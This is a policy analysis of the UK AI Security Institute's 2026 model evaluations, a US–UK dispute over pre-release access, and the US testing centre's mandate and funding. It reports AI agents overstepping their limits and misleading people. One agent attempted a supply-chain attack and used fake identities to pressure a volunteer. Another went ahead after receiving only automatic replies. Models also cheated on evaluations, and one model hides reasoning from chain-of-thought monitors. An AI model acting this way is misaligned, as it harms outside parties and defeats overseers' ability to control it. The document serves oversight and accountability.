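Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and six days later AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which covers two kinds of test. One is capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert level. No model had completed a task at that level before April 2025.

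These challenges test single skills, so the institute also built The Last Ones, a cyber range, or simulated network for practising attacks. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of a company's network, which the institute estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

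With only ten attempts, three successes would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%, assuming each attempt had the same independent chance of success. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the institute tested a newer version a month later, and it finished 6 of 10 attempts. Chance alone could explain the rise from three to six. The newer version's three successes in ten attempts on a second range, which no model had solved before, are better evidence of progress.

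AISI disclosed the limits of the April test. The range had no active defenders and little defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but declined to say whether it could break into well-defended ones. It also reported that the model failed on the second range, but warned that this did not show that the model was bad at attacking industrial machinery, because it had got stuck on the ordinary office systems it had to get through first.

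The report was published six days after Anthropic's announcement, but it did not give the dates of the tests, and the institute may have known the results for weeks. The report also covered only hacking, not biology or how well the model's safeguards held.

### The August report on 122 runs

The second case began with a failure in the institute's own laboratory. In late July the institute was comparing an existing range with a new one in 122 runs across seven models. It had given the models access to the live internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. On 28 July its security team noticed odd traffic leaving a test machine. AISI's *Incident Report* describes what staff found in the transcripts.

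In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test against real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 offered such code to an open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused. The institute found no evidence of real harm, but said that several of the actions had nearly succeeded.

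Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 2. The actions occurred in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about 21%, and in 1 of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. These shares are a poor basis for comparing the models because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, which left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

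The institute stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert and published a week later. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) gives the publication date as 4 August. The institute warned GitHub, the platform where the attack took place, before publishing, and contacted other people affected. It also planned an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

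AISI admitted several mistakes. It had not told the agents to leave the open internet alone. It had set up some tasks incorrectly, so they seemed impossible to complete by legitimate means. Nobody was watching the runs live, and the behaviour went on for three days before the alert. AISI also admitted it had been too slow to reconsider the risk of internet access as models improved.

Still, the report's title uses the phrase "unsanctioned agent behaviour". The software developer Simon Willison wrote more bluntly that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". Both descriptions are true, but the institute's wording emphasises the models' behaviour over its own decisions. The institute also called itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" in the report, which covers the failure of some of those practices.

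The institute's post does not name the open-source project or its volunteers, which protects them. It also does not name the other five models, although none of the 19 actions came from them and their developers presumably would not have objected. OpenAI's own account of the runs adds that the instructions had named several systems as out of bounds. This detail, which the institute's post omits, reflects poorly on OpenAI because it means the agents had been told of at least some limits.

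The institute took a week to report its own error in August, which is fast for a government department. But keeping the matter quiet would have been difficult, because the agent had acted on a public website, where a stranger had already challenged it, and GitHub knew. The institute's October publications are stronger evidence of voluntary openness than the August report, because nobody outside could have forced their release. It published an account of its new security measures on 1 October and a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way on 23 October.

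### GPT-6 Astra: one test, two accounts

Prompted by the July incident, the institute built simulations to test whether the model being tested would attack outside targets to finish its task. The task was a hard hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other language models simulated every website and tool, so no real system was within reach.

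OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and gave the first public account of the institute's findings in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra had carried out malicious actions, including supply-chain attacks, in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet use more explicitly. Astra often asked for permission first, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automatic replies.

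The institute issued its own account on 28 September, 25 days after the release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra carried a supply-chain attack through to the end in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the still older GPT-5.5 never did.

| | OpenAI's system card, 3 September | The institute's report, 28 September |
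|---|---|---|
| Main figure for Astra | 60 of 499 runs | 29.2% of runs |
| Older OpenAI models on the same test | No figures | 6.3% and none |
| Clearer instructions | 2 of 500 runs | Complete attacks "occasionally" |
| Asking for permission | Often | Often; the older models never asked |
| Main doubt | Astra may have known it was in a simulation | The same |
| Who controlled the text | OpenAI | The institute |

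The two main figures, 12% and 29.2%, probably come from different sets of runs. OpenAI said the institute was still running follow-up experiments, and the institute may have changed the simulations or how it counted. The increase doesn't prove that OpenAI understated the result.

The missing comparison is more important. OpenAI introduced Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and "stronger at respecting safety and security boundaries". Its own tests supported this, including a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many serious warnings. The institute found that, in one kind of situation, Astra crossed boundaries more than four times as often as its predecessor. Both results can be true, because a model may behave better in ordinary office work and worse in a hard hacking exercise. But someone who read only the system card on release day would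 have seen the institute's findings without learning that Astra had done worse than its predecessor in that situation.

The institute may not have run the older models by 3 September, in which case OpenAI had no comparison to leave out. OpenAI could have added one later, since it revised the card several times during September. According to its change log, it added an appendix on 29 September, the day after the institute's report, but not the institute's comparison.

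OpenAI's card on Astra reports unfavourable findings, including fake identities, efforts to win a project's trust before inserting harmful code, and cases where Astra recognised a reply as automatic and continued anyway. The card presents these as "UK AISI's key findings" but does not say who drafted them or whether the institute approved the wording. It reports that another outside tester, Apollo Research, had three days for its work, but does not say how long the institute had for its alignment tests.

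The title and summary of the institute's own report concern only supply-chain attacks, but the system card also includes the institute's tests of how easily people can monitor Astra. Developers watch for bad behaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The institute estimated that Astra could solve maths problems that take a person 30.9 minutes without writing any reasoning down, against 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. This means Astra can do much more thinking that no monitor can read. By 26 October none of the titles or summaries in AISI's list of posts mentioned this result, which had reached the public through the system card, a document that Astra's developer owns.

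### What each channel is good for

A system card has advantages as a place for a public tester to publish results. It appears on the day of release, when customers are deciding whether to use the model, and it reaches people who would never visit a government website. The developer can also present those results alongside its own and explain how it responded. But the developer chooses the order, emphasis and length, and can edit the card afterwards.

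The institute controls the wording of its own reports and decides when to publish them, within whatever limits ministers and developers set. These reports can contradict a company's account, as the one on Astra did. Outside referees usually don't review them, so readers depend on the institute to list their limitations, which it generally does at length. In its 1 December 2026 report on a harder cyber range called Zero Energy, it disclosed that a router fault had given the models an easier start than it intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

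Scientific papers offer more detail on method and, in a journal, independent review. *Science* put the institute's study of persuasion by chatbots through such a review. Review is too slow for a warning about a model that comes out next week, so papers suit questions that will still matter after several new models have appeared. Many researchers also post papers before review, which is quicker and leaves them in control of the text. The authors sometimes include a company that the institute tests. In October 2025 the institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute jointly reported that corrupting a model through its training data may be easier than experts had believed. Anthropic shared control of that text, but the finding was unwelcome for every developer, including Anthropic.

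### Does dependence on developers soften the reports?

If the institute's need for access to models made its reports less critical, it would tend to publish flattering results, describe bad ones vaguely or leave out names. Some of its early work fits this pattern. In the 2024 statement, AISI reported that testers had broken a language model's safeguards immediately with basic techniques, but did not say whose model it was. Three months later, it described what "several LLMs" could do in chemistry and biology, again without naming them.

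Security can explain some of that silence, since naming a product with weak safeguards invites people to attack it, but it explains less about another result in the same statement. When the institute told a model that a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended a career as a diplomat 93% of the time, compared with 13% when the parents were described as less affluent. Naming that model would not have helped an attacker. The institute may have seen the exercise as a demonstration rather than a verdict on one product, but a wish to spare a company embarrassment would explain the omission equally well.

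The institute still publishes some findings without naming the companies involved. In July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking the internal systems that frontier companies use to monitor their models, and its summary identified no company. That discretion is easy to defend because those systems are still in use on real models.

The institute looks less timid in its record from the summer of 2026. On 21 July it reported that every model it tested had, at least some of the time, tried to cheat on its hacking evaluations by taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach its goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol as 12.6%. Two weeks later the institute named Mythos 5 as the source of nearly all the actions in the institute's own incident, and in September it published the comparison that clashed badly with OpenAI's launch.

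The April findings on Mythos Preview were alarming, but they also confirmed Anthropic's public claims about its product, and evidence that a model is very good at hacking can help sell it. The July, August and September reports are a better test of whether the institute will publish findings a developer would dislike, because evidence that a model disobeys instructions is much less useful for sales.

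OpenAI did not visibly punish the institute for them. By December the institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards disabled, which it could hardly have done without the company's help. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model solved Zero Energy in all 12 attempts, although the institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage it. OpenAI's reaction is weak evidence of how other developers would react, and the institute did not get to test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 later in the year.

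Dependence therefore does not keep all harsh findings about named models out of print, but it could still affect when reports appear, how they are worded and whether some are published at all. AISI lists its publications but not its tests, so outsiders cannot work out what share of its evaluations became public or whether the unpublished ones were worse for the developers. They also cannot compare drafts with the final text.

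The access agreements and the correspondence about drafts would settle much of this, but the commercial exemption in freedom of information law could keep them private. The institute could answer part of the question without revealing any secrets by listing each completed test once the model is on sale, with the dates and whether the developer read the report beforehand and asked for changes.

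## The 2026 dispute over British access to American models

In September 2026 Anthropic released a major model without letting UK AISI test it first. Later that month, unnamed officials said the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until the US government had reviewed them. The institute could not compel either company to share a model, because its access rested on voluntary agreements and both companies were subject to US authority.

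### Access before September

Until then the arrangement had worked well for Britain. Narayan told Parliament in April 2026 that the institute had tested over 30 models. That month, eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, ministers cited the institute's results on the model in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026). On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable, a related Anthropic model, before release.

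In the same month, the US government imposed temporary export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that essentially barred foreign users, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report, reports that US officials acted after they found a jailbreak, and that the ban covered even foreign employees of American AI companies. It also reports that Anthropic took its most advanced models off the world market for several weeks, and that the company tightened its safeguards and offered the US government more early access to end the restrictions.

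The Financial Times reported in August that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to the newest models would mean. But the government had not announced any plan to make testing compulsory. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported that Narayan had told Parliament on 8 July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, and that the institute already received recent frontier models before deployment. This access made legislation less urgent only while the companies and Washington kept cooperating.

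### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Because the model has relaxed safeguards, the company restricted it to approved partners in Project Glasswing, a programme it had formed after launching the original Mythos. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". The company added that it was working with the US government to extend access to US and foreign partners.

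About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the institute had not received the model. According to ITPro, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked for this but had no confirmation. A government source said that security officials feared it was the start of a trend.

Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged the gap in a letter to the Commons Business and Trade Committee that month. Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to The Indian Express' account of the letter. Mint quotes him as saying that the institute's "trusted relationships" still let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". He gave GPT-6 Astra as an example. The reassurance was fair but limited, because such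 a range can still leave out the most dangerous model.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Burnham met Trump at the United Nations in New York the same day, while on a trip to promote the institute as a leader in AI safety. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber security policy at the White House, had asked both companies to hold new models back from the institute until a US review.

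According to CNA, Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior US administration official. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to the Bloomberg story carried by Business Standard. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Anthropic and the White House did not reply. The request is fairly well attested, with three anonymous sources that include an American and a British official, but its exact terms are unknown. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connected the request to the three models launched on 22 September and wrote that the institute would not get to test them, whereas Politico's sources had described a delay.

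On 12 October Narayan said that the institute was "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". Google had announced Argon on 30 September, so the institute may have begun testing it only after the announcement. His statement also has little bearing on the dispute, because the reported request concerned Anthropic and OpenAI, and he named only Google's model. When reporters asked about access more broadly, he said he was "very confident" that, after talks with the Americans, "we will be able to test the latest generation of models", but he did not mention Mythos 5.1.

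| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| The institute did not test Mythos 5.1 before release | De Zoete, by name |
| Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to US organisations | Anthropic's announcement |
| The institute tested GPT-6 Astra before release | De Zoete, the Cabinet Office and OpenAI |
| The White House asked for new models to go through US review first | Unnamed American and British sources |
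| The request covered Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Kelly, reading Politico's report |
| Washington asked Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 | Some British officials suspected it |
| The institute was testing Gemini 4 Argon by 12 October | Narayan, by name |

Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have followed the request so far, and gave Mythos 5.1 as the example. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that the request came before 1 September. Anthropic may have restricted the model on its own initiative after its experience in June.

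The senior US official told Politico that reviewing new models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", but Bloomberg described the request as a change of policy. The official's account is hard to reconcile with the institute's early access to Mythos, Fable and Astra, unless American testers had already finished with each model. If they had, the policy determined who tested first, and Britain may not have noticed it while the US reviews were quick.

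The institute continued to work with OpenAI after Politico's story. It published its findings on Astra four days later and had tested a newer OpenAI model by December. It is less clear whether Anthropic ever shared Mythos 5.1 with the institute.

### Why the institute had no remedy

If a company refused to give it information, the institute could not impose a fine or go to court, as a regulator usually can. De Zoete could tell MPs about the gap, and ministers could raise it with Washington.

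The British government had some influence over the companies as a customer and partner, but using it would have put investment and public services at risk over a test. In October, weeks after the refusal, the government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab with support from both companies.

The companies had much stronger reasons to please Washington. A peer told the House of Lords in June that Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act on his government's demand. After that, a company will probably treat a White House request much like an order. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, according to Minval Politika, so another export ban would have come at a very bad time.

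This episode differs from the problem that worried MPs before the 2024 election, when the institute had reportedly failed to obtain some models from the companies. Reluctant companies might respond to persuasion or public criticism, but in 2026 the obstacle seems to have been a foreign government. Even a developer that wanted British testers to see its model might have had no safe way to arrange it. A testing body that is independent of its own ministers and of the companies can therefore still depend on a foreign government.

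### Who should test first

The US argues that a model good at finding software flaws puts every network at risk, so the government should protect its own systems before anyone else handles the model. Each additional organisation that holds an unreleased model also adds some risk of theft or accident. UK AISI had demonstrated the risk of accident in July, when agents in its tests attacked outside targets on the live internet. The US officials quoted in the press did not mention that incident, but it probably weakened the British case.

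For Mythos 5.1, this argument is reasonably coherent, since Anthropic kept the model from all foreign organisations. It is weaker for models already on the market, because keeping a model from an ally's testers does very little to protect American systems if foreign customers can buy it. The best defence of the policy is that the institute often tests versions with the developers' filters switched off, which are more dangerous than the versions customers get. That would justify careful handling and perhaps a short delay.

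Britain replied that the risks cross borders and that "no country can tackle them alone". The day before Politico's report, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal in June. The breach supported Britain's point, because an American review designed to secure American systems would not necessarily have protected an Australian one.

A second tester may also find things that the first one missed, although the British government did not make this argument in its public statement. Teams build different tasks and differ in how hard they try to draw out a model's abilities. The institute's Astra tests, for example, found a weakness that OpenAI's own comparison with its older model had not shown. Those tests followed a developer's own, though, and a British test would add less if the US government had already run a similar one.

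The two positions are compatible if the American review is short, because British testers could start a week or two later and still finish before release. But without a deadline, a review can last until the model is on sale, too late for the institute to get a fault fixed before the public is exposed to it. No published account of the request gives a deadline.

### What could have secured access

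The most familiar proposal is a legal duty to let British testers examine a model before the developer sells it in the UK. In May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* called for statutory powers to replace voluntary access. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of such powers among the ten gaps it identified. The EU already has a legal power to obtain access to models. Narayan (2026) was non-committal in a letter to Byrne on 23 September, saying only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

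Such a duty would not have secured access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering it to British customers. It could have affected Opus 5.5 and the two OpenAI models, whose developers would have had to choose between disappointing the White House and launching late in Britain. Many developers would probably have launched late, and British businesses would then have had to wait for better software that rivals elsewhere were already using.

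Parliament could write a harsher rule that made access to a developer's most capable model a condition of selling any of its models in Britain. This would have covered Mythos 5.1, but Britain might have lost Claude altogether. If the US government used export controls to forbid sharing, Anthropic could not obey both governments. Britain would be relying on Anthropic to value the British market more than its relations with Washington, which seems unwise.

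A legal duty that covered only new models might have missed Mythos 5.1, which was an update to an existing model. The committee wants material changes in a system's capabilities or safeguards to trigger a fresh assessment, according to the Society for Computers & Law, and wants developers to give independent evaluators "meaningful access". If the law were badly written, a developer could comply by letting evaluators test the public version for two days. The Tony Blair Institute warned that making the AI Security Institute a regulator would threaten its status as a trusted technical body, which is a good reason to give the enforcement powers to another body.

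An agreement between governments would address what happened in September more directly, since the reported obstacle was a government. Britain could agree to let American testers go first in exchange for a fixed time limit on their review, after which the institute would receive the model. With a limit of, say, 14 days from the start of the US review, British testers might well have had Mythos 5.1 before or soon after its release. The agreement would also make it politically easier for Anthropic to share the model.

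An access agreement might require the institute to give up some control over publication. The US government could reasonably ask for strict security, and might also ask to read British reports in advance or block findings about American weaknesses. Britain would have to decide how much of that it could accept before its testers became an extension of the American system. The agreement would also last only as long as both governments wanted it to. Narayan recognised this problem in October, when he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

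A treaty among many countries would be even harder to agree than a two-country deal on testing, and would probably do less for the institute. When Burnham called for a single set of global principles and standards in September, Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". The committee wants ministers to include cooperation on model access in their objectives for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and to assess the options for a treaty. Burnham hopes to agree what he calls the Manchester Compact that year. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he acknowledged the world could not wait for the November summit.

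Testing a model that is already on general sale needs no permission from Washington. The institute could have bought access to Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna like any other customer and begun work on 22 September. This would still have been useful, because companies can fix a model after launch and customers need warnings about what they are already using. But the developers' filters would have hidden some of the models' hacking ability, and a company could close an account that kept trying to get around them. Mythos 5.1 would have remained unavailable. Later testing is a much better substitute for testing before release when a model has open weights, which anyone can download, though the developer can no longer recall the model if it proves dangerous.

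The institute's remaining asset is its expertise. Skilled outside testers find faults that developers would rather fix early, which probably helps explain why OpenAI kept sharing its models after the institute published unflattering results. Burnham relied on this expertise on 30 November when he offered the institute's help to companies and other countries. But it had not secured access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic already knew how good the institute was, and the institute may have needed to persuade the White House instead.

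Britain could try to persuade the US government by offering it early access to the institute's findings, or by testing for dangers that American teams had no time to examine. This would be politically easier than passing a new law, but it requires steady spending on staff who could earn more elsewhere. It also gives the institute a reason to stay agreeable to Washington as well as to the companies. The offer becomes less useful as America's own testers improve, because the US government most needs a British second opinion when its own testing centre is short of people or skills.

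## The US testing centre: a small unit inside a standards agency

The US government's main team for testing frontier models is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Like UK AISI, it exists by executive decision, but it has far less money and its mandate now includes opposing foreign regulation of American technology.

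### Why a measurement agency

NIST maintains the country's standards of measurement, writes technical standards that companies mostly adopt by choice, and tests products. For more than two decades it has tested face recognition software that companies submit voluntarily and published the results under the companies' names, which is a fairly close precedent for testing AI models. In 2020 Congress told NIST to research how to measure AI systems and to support voluntary standards for them. In January 2023 NIST issued a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

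The choice was also convenient because a president can add a team to an existing agency without a vote in Congress, which had passed no law on frontier AI. The British arguments for testers without enforcement powers applied equally in the United States. These were that companies are more open with such testers and that evaluation methods were still immature.

The drawback is that federal officials and the frontier companies can ignore the centre. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that neither group has a legal duty to listen to it. The centre had apparently tested one of Anthropic's models a few days before the government imposed export controls on them in June 2026, but its results seem to have had little influence on the decision.

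Other departments hold much of the government's knowledge of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so the centre has to rely on them. An earlier partnership of this kind damaged NIST's reputation. In 2006 NIST approved a method of generating random numbers for encryption that the National Security Agency (NSA) had promoted, then withdrew it in 2014 after press reports that the NSA had planted a weakness in it. Secretive partners with other aims are a greater risk to a standards agency than to most bodies, because it needs outsiders to trust its technical work.

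Some lawmakers have considered moving the centre from the Department of Commerce to the Department of Energy, War or State, according to Transformer. Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which could conflict with warning people about a profitable product. The Department of Energy has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, but moving the centre there would bring it closer to the national security establishment.

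### Three names, two mandates

The mandate changed a lot in 2025 but very little in 2026. When Commerce announced the original institute, it promised standards for the safety, security and testing of models, standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and test environments for researchers. NIST's 2024 strategy for the institute added the goal of advancing the science of AI safety. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* summarises the original aim as leading US efforts on AI safety and trust.

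The table compares those early statements with the mandate the Commerce Department issued in 2025 and the current mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

| Subject | AI Safety Institute, 2023–24 | CAISI, June 2025 | CAISSI, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | The central purpose | Not named | Not named |
| National security | One part of its testing | The main reason for testing, with cyber, biological and chemical risks as examples | Same |
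| Foreign models | No separate task | Assess adversaries' systems, their adoption abroad and possible backdoors | Same |
| Contact with industry | Voluntary agreements and a consortium | Industry's "primary point of contact" for testing and joint research | Same |
| International standards | Cooperation with allied institutes | US "dominance", with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory | US "dominance", with "NIST staff" |
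| Foreign regulation | No task | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" rules | Same |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authentication | Not named | Not named |

In 2025 the department complained that "censorship and regulations" had operated "under the guise of national security", according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. The charge was odd because the institute had never had the power to regulate anyone, and especially because the new mandate made national security the main subject of its tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, nevertheless welcomed the attention to the risks of both domestic and foreign models.

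The centre's current mandate is to focus on "demonstrable risks". The mandate gives examples and leaves room for others, but the phrase discourages work on dangers that nobody has yet demonstrated. In 2025 this might have excluded the risk of an AI system escaping its operators' control. That risk has been harder to exclude since the summer of 2026, when agents at several organisations attacked real targets during tests. The technical staff kept their interest in safety regardless of the mandate's wording. Transformer reports that Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI, is the centre's head of AI safety, and that testing and research went on much as they had under Biden.

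The tasks on foreign regulation and "dominance" of standards are stranger for a testing body. If the centre reported that a popular American model readily helped users make a chemical weapon, a foreign regulator could cite the report as a reason to restrict the model. Doing its testing job well would then make the centre's diplomatic job harder. Serving as industry's main contact creates a milder version of the same problem. It saves companies from dealing with half a dozen agencies, but it gives the centre a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests.

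The 2026 revision mostly replaced "AI" with "SI", short for super intelligence, which is Trump's preferred term for AI according to Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. Nothing else in the text suggests that the centre's work excludes today's models, although researchers normally reserve "super intelligence" for systems far more capable than people. The revision also stopped naming the Information Technology Laboratory, which does much of NIST's other AI work, as the centre's partner on standards, though that may only be a drafting change.

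### What protects the centre in law

The centre is part of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, and the president can dismiss the heads of both. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story, misleadingly calls the centre "an independent division of the Commerce Department". In June 2026 FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* noted that the centre "lacks a formal authorization from Congress". No law specific to the centre fixes its director's term, limits the grounds for dismissal or gives the centre a right to publish. The administration therefore broke no such law in 2026 when it removed a new director after four days and later stopped the centre's public reports on models.

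Some general laws protect the centre indirectly. Statutes establish NIST and require it to work on measuring AI, so a president could not lawfully abolish all of that work by decree. Career employees have civil service protections, and the Freedom of Information Act covers the centre's records, with exemptions for classified and commercially confidential material. Congress has also given the centre its own funding, but Roll Call (2026) reports that the amount for fiscal 2026 was "up to $10 million", which sets a maximum but no minimum.

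The centre's legal status is therefore closer to UK AISI's than the word "independent" suggests. In 2025 Lutnick, the commerce secretary, could rename it and rewrite its tasks as freely as Kyle did with UK AISI.

### The money

For fiscal 2026, which ended in September 2026, the centre had the $10 million from Congress and part of a loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to federal technology. According to IFP, a think tank in Washington, the loan is worth $10 million spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. Half of it falls in each year, so the centre had about $15 million for 2026. The loan was for evaluating models and helping federal agencies adopt AI securely, a narrower purpose than that of the centre as a whole. Once the loan runs out, the annual budget falls back to about $10 million unless Congress provides more.

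Press comparisons of the centre's funding with UK AISI's differ mainly in whether they include the loan. Transformer, which includes it, says UK AISI has almost six times the centre's funding. The Associated Press story in Independent en Español counts only the $10 million and puts the centre's budget at about an eighth of UK AISI's.

UK AISI's £66 million a year is about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound, roughly the average rate for 2025. That is 5.9 times $15 million and 8.8 times $10 million. The Associated Press may have arrived at eight times by taking the British settlement as about £60 million a year, or $80 million, and comparing it with the American appropriation of $10 million.

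Both ratios may already be out of date, because the extra money in Britain's October 2026 Budget could raise UK AISI's funding to about £106 million a year. At the same exchange rate, that is 14 times $10 million.

IFP estimates that a technical employee costs the centre about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing. The estimate is based on a salary of $195,200, almost the same as UK AISI's usual maximum of £145,000, so the American centre's main disadvantage is the number of staff it can afford. Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff.

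The president requested $27 million for the centre for fiscal 2027, with the increase meant for rapid testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of progress in AI. IFP thinks that $26 million would support basic evaluations and standards, and that the centre would need $84 million to do all the work assigned to it in the administration's AI Action Plan. IFP is a think tank campaigning for a bigger centre, so it isn't neutral, but others can check the staffing assumptions it published.

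One of IFP's comparisons looks wrong. It says the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of its budget that Britain spends on testing. The £66 million Britain spends on testing is about 0.005% of its public spending of around £1.3 trillion. The same share of about $7 trillion in US federal spending is roughly $350 million, which is still more than 20 times what the centre gets.

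### How the centre gets models, expertise and tests

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums of understanding that gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. The centre renegotiated and extended these agreements in May 2026, adding Google, Microsoft and xAI. That month, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing the three new agreements and gave no reason. The removal made it harder for outsiders to learn what the companies had promised, though it did not end the agreements.

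OpenAI reported in 2025 that the centre's engineers, working under these agreements, had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent could take control of the session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

The centre's public record since then looks weaker. Transformer found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by the American centre. The centre may have found fewer vulnerabilities because it has fewer people, and it may also have reported some privately.

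Government departments contribute through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which the institute set up in November 2024 and chaired. Its first members were the Department of Defense, including the NSA, the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They can help design tests in subjects where NIST lacks classified knowledge. The centre's current mandate does not name the taskforce, but it requires the centre to work with most of the same departments, as well as the intelligence agencies and the White House science office.

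The industry consortium is much larger. NIST launched it in February 2024 with more than 200 companies, universities and nonprofits to work on guidelines and methods for tasks such as evaluating capabilities and marking AI-generated content. Developers that join do not have to hand over their models. The consortium has left little public record of its work for its size, and the centre's current mandate does not mention it. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell which members influenced which guidance, or whether large companies had more say than the universities.

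Members join the consortium through a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a type of contract that Congress created in 1986 so that federal laboratories could work with outsiders. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and facilities but can't pay its partner, though the partner may contribute money.

Under the law on these agreements, the laboratory must not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from the partner. It may withhold for up to five years any new information from the joint work that would have been a trade secret had it come from the partner, but officials can still choose to publish it. Five years covers several generations of AI models.

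| Partner | Instrument | What the centre gets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary agreements, 2024, later renegotiated | Models before and after release |
| Google, Microsoft and xAI | Voluntary agreements, May 2026 | Models to test |
| Other federal departments | TRAINS taskforce | Specialist and secret knowledge |
| Consortium members | Consortium CRADA | Help with guidelines and methods |
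| Scale AI | Its own CRADA, announced February 2025 | New tests |

Scale AI, a company that builds data sets and evaluations, took 20 months to produce its first public result with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could serve good or bad purposes. The government chose the subject, and experts wrote realistic, ambiguous questions because existing tests mostly contained openly harmful requests. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train models on them.

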